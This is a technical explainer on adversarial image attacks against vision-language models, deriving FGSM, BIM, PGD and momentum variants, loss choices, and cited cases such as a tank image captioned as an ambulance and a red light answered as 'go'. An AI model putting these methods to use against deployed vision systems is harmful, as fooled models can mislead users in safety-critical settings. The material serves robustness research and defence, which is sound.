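# Adversarial images against vision-language models: BIM, PGD and momentum attacks compared

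## How a small change to an image can alter a model's answer

An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but a machine-learning model that handled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. It also occurs in vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and either produce text or score how well the two match. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered a picture of a military tank, and Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, then described it as an ambulance.

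The standard methods for making such images are the basic iterative method (BIM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). Each repeats, with variations, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes little computation. FGSM uses the model only to find out whether slightly raising each pixel's value would make the correct answer more or less likely.

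### From pixels to words

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A preprocessing step resizes the grid to dimensions the model accepts and normalises the values, typically by dividing by 255, subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. The vision encoder then divides the image into square patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a vector of numbers that summarises it. A projector converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for word vectors. The language model processes the image and text vectors as one sequence and computes a score, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the possible next token. It then selects one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

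LLaVA, an open research model, uses a simple connection between an existing vision encoder and an existing language model. In the original version, a single matrix W turns the image vectors Z into word-like vectors H = W·Z (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and raises the input size to 336 × 336 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Patches of 14 × 14 pixels then give 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. According to the recap in *X-LLaVA* (2024), each vector holds 1,024 numbers when it leaves the encoder and, in the larger version of the model, 5,120 after projection.

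Alibaba's Qwen models follow the same plan without a fixed input size. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes preprocessing that rounds height and width to multiples of 28, an encoder that works on 14-pixel patches, and a two-layer network that merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 1,024 such vectors (*VTCBench*, 2025), which the language model receives just as it receives word embeddings (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the three modules but also feeds features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so a pixel can affect the answer by several routes.

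Almost everything on this path is ordinary differentiable arithmetic. Resizing takes weighted averages of pixels, normalisation subtracts and divides, and the network layers multiply matrices and apply functions with known slopes. The chain rule therefore links the two ends. If L is a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from some answer, then its derivative with respect to a pixel x is the product of the derivatives of the stages in between:

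∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂(logits) · ∂(logits)/∂H · ∂H/∂Z · ∂Z/∂x

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass. Training uses derivatives to adjust the weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Rounding pixels to whole numbers when saving the file and picking a single token at the end have no useful derivative. Attackers avoid the second problem by differentiating the logits, which vary smoothly, instead of the chosen token.

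L differs between kinds of VLM. A contrastive model scores how well images and texts match instead of producing text. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) after training it on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each outputs a vector of length 1. In the notation of *DiffCLIP* (2025), the score of image i with text j is uᵢ·vⱼ/τ, where u and v are the image and text vectors and τ is a scaling constant. Training raises the scores of matching pairs and lowers those of the others. To classify an image, the user supplies candidate captions and takes the one with the highest score, so an attacker only has to change which caption scores highest.

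A generative model such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL writes its answer, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the image, the question and the tokens before it:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) · p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) · …

The negative logarithm of this product is a sum and is a natural loss. The two kinds of model also share parts. LLaVA takes its vision encoder from CLIP, and the Qwen Team trained the Qwen2.5-VL encoder with a CLIP-style objective before connecting it to the language model. A perturbation that shifts the image embedding can therefore affect both kinds of model.

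NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. The image shows a red traffic light, the question is "should I stop or go?", and the loss is the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go". After 4 of 20 steps, the logits were 13.1 for "stop" and 11.8 for "go". After 8 steps they were 9.1 and 13.3, and after all 20 they were 5.6 and 13.7. Most of the change came from the fall in the logit of "stop". The same procedure also made the model answer "eject", a word that does not appear in the question. This is possible because a generative VLM is in effect a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. The example illustrates the mechanism, but one image and one model are not enough to establish how often the attack works.

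### The perturbation budget and its units

An attack that could change pixels without limit would prove nothing, since it could paint an ambulance over the tank. Evaluations therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, and the usual way to measure it is the ℓ∞ norm (also "max norm"), which is the largest change to any single value:

max over all i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. An ℓ₂ limit restricts the overall Euclidean length of the perturbation, and an ℓ₀ limit restricts the number of values that change. None of these norms directly measures how visible the change is. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose ℓ∞ as a natural way to limit perturbations and left fuller measures of perceptual similarity to later work.

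Papers report ε on at least three scales, and confusing them can seriously misrepresent a result. On the 0 to 255 scale, ε = 8 means eight brightness levels, or 8/255. On a 0 to 1 scale, the same budget is about 0.031. Zini and colleagues use the 0 to 1 scale with budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which are about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255. The third scale measures pixel values after normalisation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) report an example with ε = 0.007, which they explain is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after their network converts it to real numbers. That budget is 1/255, but a reader who assumed a 0 to 1 scale would get nearly 2/255.

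In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments at or below 16/255, because viewers perceive a change of that size as slight noise, if they perceive it at all. A budget of 13/255 is near the top of that range, and 51/255 is more than three times its upper limit.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the model under test and can compute its gradients exactly. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the victim, whose weights may be secret. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes transfer to different models learning similar decision boundaries around the same image. Zini and colleagues use an attack that falls between the two. They compute gradients only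 through the vision encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four VLMs they attacked, so they never use the language model's weights to make the image. Since developers reuse encoders (the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL share one), access to a small open model can give an attacker partial access to a large one.

The attacker's aim matters as much as the access. Write F for the model and δ for the perturbation. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, put the two standard aims as optimisation problems under the same budget:

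- untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(F(x + δ), true answer)
- targeted: choose δ to minimise L(F(x + δ), chosen answer)

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ in code by a minus sign and a label, but targeted attacks are much harder. At 13/255, Zini and colleagues' untargeted images changed the meaning of the description in at least 93% of trials on each of four open models. When they tried to make the model describe a particular second image, paired at random with the first, the success rate ranged from 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision. The untargeted rates barely rose at larger budgets, so the high rates do not depend on perturbations that people might notice.

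### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose the attack is untargeted, so the attacker wants the loss on the correct answer to rise. An image has n values, and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to value i. For small changes, a linear approximation gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term contains one δ only, and the budget lets each δ range independently between −ε and +ε. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one by one. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Put together, this is FGSM:

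x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Under the ℓ∞ budget, the size of each derivative affects this rise but not the step, so a pixel with little effect on the loss changes by as much as one with a large effect. Under an ℓ₂ budget, the best step would be in the direction of the gradient itself. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it, and uses the loss for the chosen answer.

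Invisible changes to an image can alter a model's answer because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 values, and the log-odds between "stop" and "go" depend on each value with a slope of magnitude only 0.001, on the 0 to 1 scale. With ε = 8/255, changing one value can shift the log-odds by about 0.00003. Changing every value in the direction that favours "go" shifts them by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7, which multiplies the odds by about 112. A model that favoured "stop" by 50 to 1 would now favour "go" by about 2 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, the output can move by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. This shift grows with the number of inputs even when ε, the largest change allowed to any one of them, stays the same.

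Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions to the output mostly cancel. If each value in the example moved up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the typical shift would be about 0.012, which is √n ≈ 388 times smaller than the adversarial shift. Training on random noise therefore gives little protection. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images after ordinary training and 86.2% after training with random ±ε noise. Training on FGSM images reduced this to 17.9%.

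### Why one step is often not enough

For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact and FGSM is the best possible attack within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a generous budget of 0.25, or 64/255. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at the clean image can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget.

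A two-pixel example shows how several small steps can work better than one large step. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels as fractions of ε, each between −1 and 1, and let the loss change by a + 0.5b − 2ab. Both slopes are positive at the start, so FGSM sets a = b = 1. The loss then changes by 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, which means the attack has made the model more confident in the right answer. An attack that takes steps of 0.2 and recomputes the gradient after each one starts in the same direction. After two steps the slope for b is negative, so b reverses, and the attack ends at a = 1, b = −1, where the loss has risen by 2.5.

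Real classifiers show the same pattern. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard image classifier, on 50,000 images. FGSM roughly halved its accuracy at the smallest budget, 2/255, but accuracy fell little further until 32/255. It approached zero only near 128/255, where the noise also hides the picture from people. Small repeated steps worked better than FGSM at every budget below 48/255. On two sets of small images, Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, successful perturbations agreed less with the gradient at the clean image, and some pointed partly against it.

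Goodfellow and colleagues used linearity both to build an attack, FGSM, and to explain why adversarial images exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation by computing the separate linear pieces of a network between an image and its FGSM version. The adversarial image lay many pieces away, and FGSM directions tended to cross more pieces than random directions did, which the paper takes as a refutation. This is evidence against the explanation, but weaker evidence against the method, since neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes. FGSM only needs the gradient's signs at the starting point to remain a fair guide for the length of the step.

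### From classifiers to vision-language models

Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM in December 2014. In July 2016, Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM, which takes many small FGSM steps and clips the result to the budget after each one. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues used similar updates from random starting points, called the method PGD, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running sum of earlier gradients, in October 2017.

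The purpose of adding momentum was to make images crafted against one model more likely to fool others. Iteration had raised the white-box success rate on Inception v3 from 72.3% to 100%, but the resulting images fooled a related model, Inception v4, only 22.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for one-step images. Adding momentum raised the rate on Inception v4 to 48.8% and kept the white-box rate at 100%. The method won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

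All of this work concerned classifiers. Attacks on generative VLMs followed in 2023, once open models such as LLaVA let researchers compute gradients. Zini and colleagues point to two early lines of work. Schlarmann and Hein computed gradients through all of OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, while Zhao and colleagues made adversarial images using CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, and transferred them to other VLMs. Zini and colleagues' own 2026 attack uses 50 iterations of BIM, which they call I-FGSM.

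## The update rules of BIM, PGD and the momentum method

BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM all take repeated steps of a fixed size α and keep the total perturbation within the budget ε. They differ in the starting image and in whether each step uses the sign of the latest gradient or of a running sum of gradients.

In the formulas below, x is the clean image, x(t) is the image after t steps, and T is the total number of steps. The correct answer is y, and L(x, y) is the loss on that answer. Many papers write this loss as J. The sign function replaces each derivative in the gradient ∇L(x(t), y) with +1 or −1 (or with 0 if the derivative is 0). For a VLM, the loss also depends on the question, which stays fixed during the attack.

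### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues define BIM by a starting point and an update:

x(0) = x

x(t+1) = Clip{x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))}

The clip acts on each pixel value i separately:

Clip{x′}ᵢ = min{255, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}

The inner maximum raises a value that has fallen below 0 or below xᵢ − ε, and the outer minimum lowers one that has risen above 255 or above xᵢ + ε. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 250 anywhere from 242 to 255. Both limits depend on the clean image and stay the same at every step, so the total change never exceeds ε. Kurakin and colleagues use whole-number pixel values and α = 1/255, so an ordinary 8-bit file can store every intermediate image exactly.

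Some later papers, including *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues, 2024) and *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), write BIM without the clip and set α = ε/T. T steps of size ε/T cannot add up to more than ε, so the image stays within the budget, although the attacker still has to keep values between 0 and 255. The two versions can produce different images. Without the clip, a value reaches the edge of the budget only if its derivative has the same sign at every step. If T = 10 and the sign differs once, the value ends 0.8ε from where it started. With larger steps and the clip, the value can still reach the edge after such a reversal.

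The targeted version, with y* as the chosen answer, subtracts the step as in FGSM:

x(t+1) = Clip{x(t) − α · sign(∇L(x(t), y*))}

Kurakin and colleagues set y* to the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. They worked with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and where an untargeted attack can succeed merely by changing the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another.

### Projected gradient descent

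PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues used for their experiments, starts from a random point:

x(0) = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

x(t+1) = Π{x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))}

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest image inside it. PGD has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues step along the sign of the gradient because every value then moves by α, whatever the scale of the gradient, which makes the step size easier to choose.

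Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection and clipping are the same operation. Suppose a step has produced the image z. The nearest allowed image w minimises

(w₁ − z₁)² + (w₂ − z₂)² + … + (wₙ − zₙ)², subject to |wᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Each term and each constraint involves a single pixel value, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. If zᵢ is within ε of xᵢ, the best choice is to leave zᵢ unchanged. Otherwise, the best choice is the nearer of xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, which is what the clip returns. The limits of 0 and 255 only narrow the interval. Under an ℓ₂ limit, projection shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor. A perturbation of (3, −1) becomes (2, −1) under an ℓ∞ limit of 2, but about (1.90, −0.63) under an ℓ₂ limit of 2.

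PGD is worth repeating because each random start can lead to a different image, whereas BIM returns the same image each time it runs on the same inputs. With R restarts, the attacker runs PGD from R independent random points and either keeps the run with the highest loss or counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds. The computation grows in proportion to R.

To explore the loss around individual images from two datasets of small pictures, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 points per image. The runs reached very similar losses, even though the maxima they found were far apart, with perturbations at nearly right angles to one another. A single run therefore gives a good estimate of how high the loss can go, but for some images the attack's success still depends on the starting point. A digit classifier that the researchers had trained to resist PGD was 93.2% accurate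 under a 40-step attack with one start and 90.4% accurate with 20.

A random start can also increase the number of steps needed. If a value starts at one edge of the budget and the best choice is at the other, it needs 2ε/α steps to get there. From the clean image, it needs at most ε/α steps, rounded up to a whole number, to reach either edge.

### The momentum method

Dong and colleagues start MI-FGSM from the clean image with an accumulator g that is zero everywhere:

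x(0) = x, g(0) = 0

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇L(x(t), y) / ‖∇L(x(t), y)‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1))

The accumulator holds one number for each pixel value, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. The ℓ₁ norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, so they need no clip to stay within the budget. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, write the same update with BIM's clip around the last line, which permits any step size.

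Let ĝ(s) be the normalised gradient that the attacker computes at step s. Expanding the recursion gives

g(t) = ĝ(t) + μ · ĝ(t−1) + μ² · ĝ(t−2) + … + μᵗ⁻¹ · ĝ(1)

If μ = 0.5, a gradient counts half as much one step later and a quarter as much two steps later. If μ = 1, a common setting, the accumulator is a plain sum, so all gradients count equally.

Dong and colleagues normalise each gradient because its scale varies from step to step, and they note that any norm would work. For example, the usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, and its gradient is typically close to zero while p is near 1 and larger once p has fallen. Without normalisation, gradients from late in the attack would far outweigh the early ones in the accumulator.

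The idea comes from heavy-ball momentum, a method for minimising a function f that adds a fraction of the previous movement to each new step:

x(t+1) = x(t) − α · ∇f(x(t)) + β · (x(t) − x(t−1))

Long and colleagues point out that convergence guarantees for the heavy-ball method do not carry over to MI-FGSM, which adds a sign function, gradient normalisation and a limit on the perturbation. When a pixel value stays at this limit, its momentum in the heavy-ball method is zero, because that momentum comes from the previous movement. MI-FGSM accumulates gradients instead, so its accumulator can keep growing while the pixel value is stuck.

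MI-FGSM can be made targeted in the same way as BIM. The formula for the targeted accumulator in Dong and colleagues' paper is missing a gradient symbol in the numerator, evidently a misprint.

### One family

Three substitutions connect the methods:

- Setting μ = 0 in MI-FGSM leaves only the current gradient, divided by a positive number. Dividing by a positive number changes no signs, so the step is the same as in BIM.
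- Setting u = 0 in PGD gives BIM, since projection onto an ℓ∞ budget is clipping.
- Running BIM for a single step of size ε gives FGSM.

These identities hold only if the step size, the number of steps and the treatment of the 0 to 255 range also match. If PGD runs for 100 steps and BIM for 10, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the number of steps.

The starting point and the accumulator are independent choices, so an attacker can combine a random start with momentum. One step of PGD differs from FGSM because a pixel's perturbation that starts at −0.75ε and rises by ε ends at only 0.25ε.

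### A worked example with two pixels

This example uses two pixel values, with a budget of ε = 2/255, a step of α = 1/255 and μ = 1. The table gives their changes from the clean image in brightness levels. To isolate the effect of the update rules, the example gives all three attacks the same three gradients, already divided by their ℓ₁ norms.

| Step | Gradient | BIM | MI-FGSM accumulator | MI-FGSM | PGD |
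|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.3) | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.2) | (2, −1) | (2.3, 0.1) | (2, 2) | (1.5, −0.5) |

In the third step, BIM moves the first pixel to 3 and the clip returns it to 2. MI-FGSM moves both pixels to 3 and the clip returns both to 2. PGD takes the same steps as BIM but never reaches the budget's edge, so it ends at its starting point plus (3, −1).

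BIM and MI-FGSM differ on the second pixel. Its gradient turns negative at the second step, and BIM immediately starts lowering the pixel. MI-FGSM keeps raising it because the initial 0.4 outweighs the later −0.1 and −0.2. With μ = 0.5, the accumulator for this pixel would be 0.4, then 0.1, then −0.15, so the pixel would reverse one step later than in BIM, and the attack would end at (2, 1).

Moving a pixel against its current gradient helps if the gradient's reversal is a local irregularity that would soon disappear, but hurts if the slope has really changed. The first pixel's accumulator is 2.3 after three steps, so if its next gradients were all −0.9, the accumulator would fall to 1.4, then 0.5, then −0.4. MI-FGSM would hold the pixel at the edge for two more steps and move it back only on the third, whereas BIM would move it back immediately.

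The example cannot show which attack is stronger, because real gradients depend on the point where the attacker computes them. After two steps, BIM is at (2, 0) and MI-FGSM is at (2, 2), and a real model's gradients would normally differ between these points. With PGD, the gradients would differ from the first step onward.

The loss from the previous section, a + 0.5b − 2ab, gives real gradients for comparing MI-FGSM with BIM. Here a and b are changes as fractions of ε. With steps of 0.2 and μ = 1, MI-FGSM follows exactly the same path as BIM. After two steps, the accumulator for b is 0.48, but the next normalised gradient is −0.6, so the sum is negative and b reverses direction immediately. Momentum prevents a reversal only when the new gradient is weak compared with the accumulated one.

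### Nesterov and variance-tuned versions

Lin and colleagues compare making an adversarial image to training a network. The image corresponds to the weights, the surrogate model to the training data, and the victim models to the test data. On this analogy, techniques that help a trained network generalise might also help an image transfer. Their NI-FGSM borrows from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a variant of momentum that computes the gradient a little further ahead:

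x_ahead(t) = x(t) + α · μ · g(t)

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇L(x_ahead(t), y) / ‖∇L(x_ahead(t), y)‖₁

x(t+1) = Clip{x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1))}

NI-FGSM uses the look-ahead point only to compute the gradient, and the step itself still starts from x(t). In the example with the loss a + 0.5b − 2ab, the slope for b at the second step is +0.1 at the current point and −0.17 at the look-ahead point. The accumulator for b therefore falls to 0.07 in NI-FGSM, whereas it rises to 0.48 in MI-FGSM. Both attacks still increase b at this step, but the slope used by NI-FGSM turns negative one step earlier.

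The choice of normalisation matters much more in NI-FGSM than in MI-FGSM. Dividing by the ℓ₁ norm makes the absolute entries of a gradient add up to 1, so on an image with 150,528 values they average about 0.000007. With μ = 1, the first look-ahead then moves each value by about 0.000007 of a step on average. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead makes the average absolute entry 1, and the first look-ahead moves each value by a full step on average. MI-FGSM gives the same image either way, because it uses only the signs of the accumulator. The printed NI-FGSM formula uses the ℓ₁ norm and so has almost no look-ahead on a large image, which is why anyone reproducing a result should check which normalisation the code uses.

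Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, start from the observation that momentum uses gradients only at points along the attack's own path. Their VMI-FGSM also samples the surroundings. At each step, the attacker draws N random neighbours of the current image, with each pixel value shifted by up to βε, and computes

v(t+1) = (average gradient over the N neighbours) − ∇L(x(t), y)

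Wang and He call v the gradient variance, though it is a difference between gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. The correction, which starts at v(0) = 0, enters the accumulator one step later:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + (∇L(x(t), y) + v(t)) / ‖∇L(x(t), y) + v(t)‖₁

The sign step is the same as in MI-FGSM. Suppose a pixel's gradient was −0.1 at the previous image and the average over the neighbours was +0.3. The correction is the difference, +0.4. If the gradient at the current image is still −0.1, adding the correction gives the neighbourhood average, +0.3. When the gradient has barely changed since the last step, VMI-FGSM therefore replaces it with an average over a region, which smooths differences between nearby points rather than between successive steps, as momentum does.

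Wang and He used 20 neighbours, so each step takes 21 gradient computations, compared with one for MI-FGSM. They set β = 1.5, which places some neighbours outside the perturbation budget. The output image still stays within the budget because the neighbours are only used to compute gradients.

Wang and He's variants belong to the same family as the other methods. If β = 0, all neighbours coincide with the current image, so the correction vanishes and VMI-FGSM becomes MI-FGSM. If μ = 0, NI-FGSM has no momentum or look-ahead and becomes BIM.

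### How Adam differs

Some attackers use Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, in place of a sign-based rule. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages, one of the gradients and one of their squares. Adapted to an attack that raises the loss within a budget, the update is

m(t+1) = β₁ · m(t) + (1 − β₁) · ∇L(x(t), y)

s(t+1) = β₂ · s(t) + (1 − β₂) · (∇L(x(t), y))²

x(t+1) = Clip{x(t) + α · m̂ / (√ŝ + 10⁻⁸)}

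The squares, square roots and divisions apply to each pixel value separately. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides m(t+1) by 1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹ to get m̂, and s(t+1) by 1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹ to get ŝ. The constant 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba write it as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.

MI-FGSM divides the whole gradient by one number and then keeps only the signs of the accumulated entries. Adam divides each entry by the typical size of that entry's own past gradients, so the step depends on how consistent those gradients have been. In the two-pixel example, with Kingma and Ba's defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam moves the second pixel up by 1, then by 0.47, then by 0.05, and ends at about (2, 1.52). By the third step, the evidence for raising the second pixel is weak in both methods, but MI-FGSM still moves it by a full step, while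 Adam barely moves it.

Adam's step is usually no larger than α but can exceed it. Kingma and Ba show that the worst case is a value whose gradient was zero at every earlier step. With Adam's default settings, such a value can move by about 3.2α in one step. Setting α = ε/T therefore does not guarantee that Adam stays within the budget, so the clip is necessary.

If both β₁ and β₂ are zero, m̂ is the current gradient and √ŝ is its absolute value, so their ratio is the gradient's sign. As Long and colleagues note, Adam then becomes sign descent, and adding the clip gives BIM. Tao and colleagues similarly rewrite the sign step for a pixel with gradient gᵢ as (α/|gᵢ|) · gᵢ, which is an ordinary gradient step with a step size of α/|gᵢ|. This step size grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero, so a sign-based attack keeps moving the pixel by α even near a maximum, where smaller steps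 would help. If the best value for a pixel is half a level above its current one and α is one level, BIM alternates between the two values on either side of the best one. Tao and colleagues propose replacing the sign with a separate step size for each pixel that can shrink during the attack but never grow.

### Loose names

Authors use the names of these attacks loosely, so the name in a results table is often not enough to identify the algorithm, and the starting point is a common source of confusion. Mądry and colleagues' formula for PGD contains only the update, and they describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially" PGD. The random start appears in their account of the experiments. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, define PGD as starting from either the clean image or a random point.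 They then attack Qwen models from the clean image, which makes the attack BIM in the terminology used here. Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, gives BIM and PGD the same update but starts BIM from a zero perturbation and PGD from a uniform random one. Only the description of PGD mentions keeping the best perturbation from any step, so the start may not be the only difference.

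The clip is a poor way to tell the methods apart, because Kurakin and colleagues' original BIM also has one. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as I-FGSM with a clip and a random start because its version of I-FGSM uses α = ε/T and needs no clip.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) both print BIM's update with the budget ε in place of the step size α. Taken literally, this formula makes every step as large as the whole budget. On the loss a + 0.5b − 2ab, the first step would reach the FGSM image at (1, 1), where both slopes are negative. The second would return to the clean image, and the attack would keep alternating between the two.

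The sign function needs checking too. Dong and colleagues drop it for their ℓ₂ versions, FGM and MI-FGM, which divide the gradient or accumulator by its ℓ₂ norm and step in that direction. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) follows the same convention. By this convention, an iterative attack without the sign is I-FGM, even if a paper or its code uses another name. Dropping the sign also changes what α means. With the sign, a step of one level moves every value by one level. Without it, α is the ℓ₂ length of the whole step, so a one-level step spread evenly over 150,528 values moves each by only about 0.003 levels. An attack that drops the sign but keeps the same α and number of steps would barely change the image.

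The sign of the step alone does not show whether an attack is targeted. Long and colleagues subtract the step in an untargeted attack because they define their function as the negative of the loss. Paredes La Torre also subtracts the step, but defines y as the correct answer. With an ordinary loss, subtracting the gradient would make that answer more likely. The paper's appendix gives the objective as minimising the loss on a chosen wrong action, which fits the minus sign.

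An attack can use momentum even if its name doesn't mention it. Auto-PGD (APGD), for example, includes a momentum term. Readers can check the code for an accumulator, a variable that carries gradients or past movements from one iteration to the next. If the code creates that variable inside the loop or resets it to zero at every step, the attack is BIM or PGD, even if the settings list μ = 1.

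## Choosing the loss: the answer, the image embedding or the match with a text

BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM need only the gradient of the loss L from the model, so they raise or lower whatever differentiable quantity the attacker chooses. That choice can decide how well the attack works. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5 at 2/255 and varied only how they measured the distance between two image embeddings. The model's caption score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 10.8 with one measure, but only to 70.0 with another. Comparing the three methods therefore means little unless they all use the same loss.

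Most attacks on VLMs use one of these losses or a combination of them:

| Loss | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack | The gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of an answer | raises it for the correct answer | lowers it for the chosen answer | the whole model |
| Distance between image embeddings | raises the distance from the clean image | lowers the distance to a target image | the vision encoder |
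| Cosine similarity of image and text | lowers it for a true caption | raises it for a chosen caption | the image encoder of a CLIP-type model |

Similarity and distance take opposite signs in the loss, and code often flips the sign again because optimisation software usually minimises. Zini and colleagues, for example, define their untargeted loss as the negative of the distance and then subtract the loss's gradient, which increases the distance.

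### The loss on an answer

For an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, given the adversarial image x′ and the question q:

L(x′, q, y) = −log p(y₁ | x′, q) − log p(y₂ | x′, q, y₁) − …

Researchers usually call this the token cross-entropy. To compute it, the attacker feeds the answer into the model after the image and the question. One forward pass then gives every term, so the model does not have to generate text during the attack.

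Each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier tokens of y. When the model generates the answer itself, one wrong token near the start can lead to a different answer, so a lower loss does not always mean a better targeted attack. If each token of a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the loss is 2.23, and a model that always picks the most likely token writes the answer exactly. If the first token has a probability of 0.3 and the other nine have 0.9, the loss is slightly lower, at 2.15, but the model may well begin with a different token.

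Untargeted attacks have a different difficulty. Many wordings can be right, so an attack can make the original one unlikely without making the model wrong about the picture. In *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an attack through the whole of LLaVA changed the caption "a dog laying on the ground" to "a small puppy sitting on a fence", and "a dessert on a plate" to "a pastry with chocolate sauce". The second new caption may still be true.

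If the answer is a single token, the attacker can compute the loss directly from the logits. NVIDIA's traffic-light attack minimises the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go". This difference equals the log-odds of "stop" against "go", because the normalising sum over the vocabulary cancels. The loss doesn't include other tokens, so a third word could in principle become more likely than both. The cross-entropy of "go" includes every logit, so lowering it also pushes down the other tokens.

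The main drawback of the answer loss is the amount of computation it requires. The attack has to backpropagate through the language model, which holds most of the parameters, and every additional question needs another pass.

### The distance between image embeddings

An attacker can avoid the language model by stopping at the vision encoder. Write E(x) for the encoder's output and m for the number of entries in it. Zini and colleagues use the mean squared error between the embedding of x′ and that of a comparison image z:

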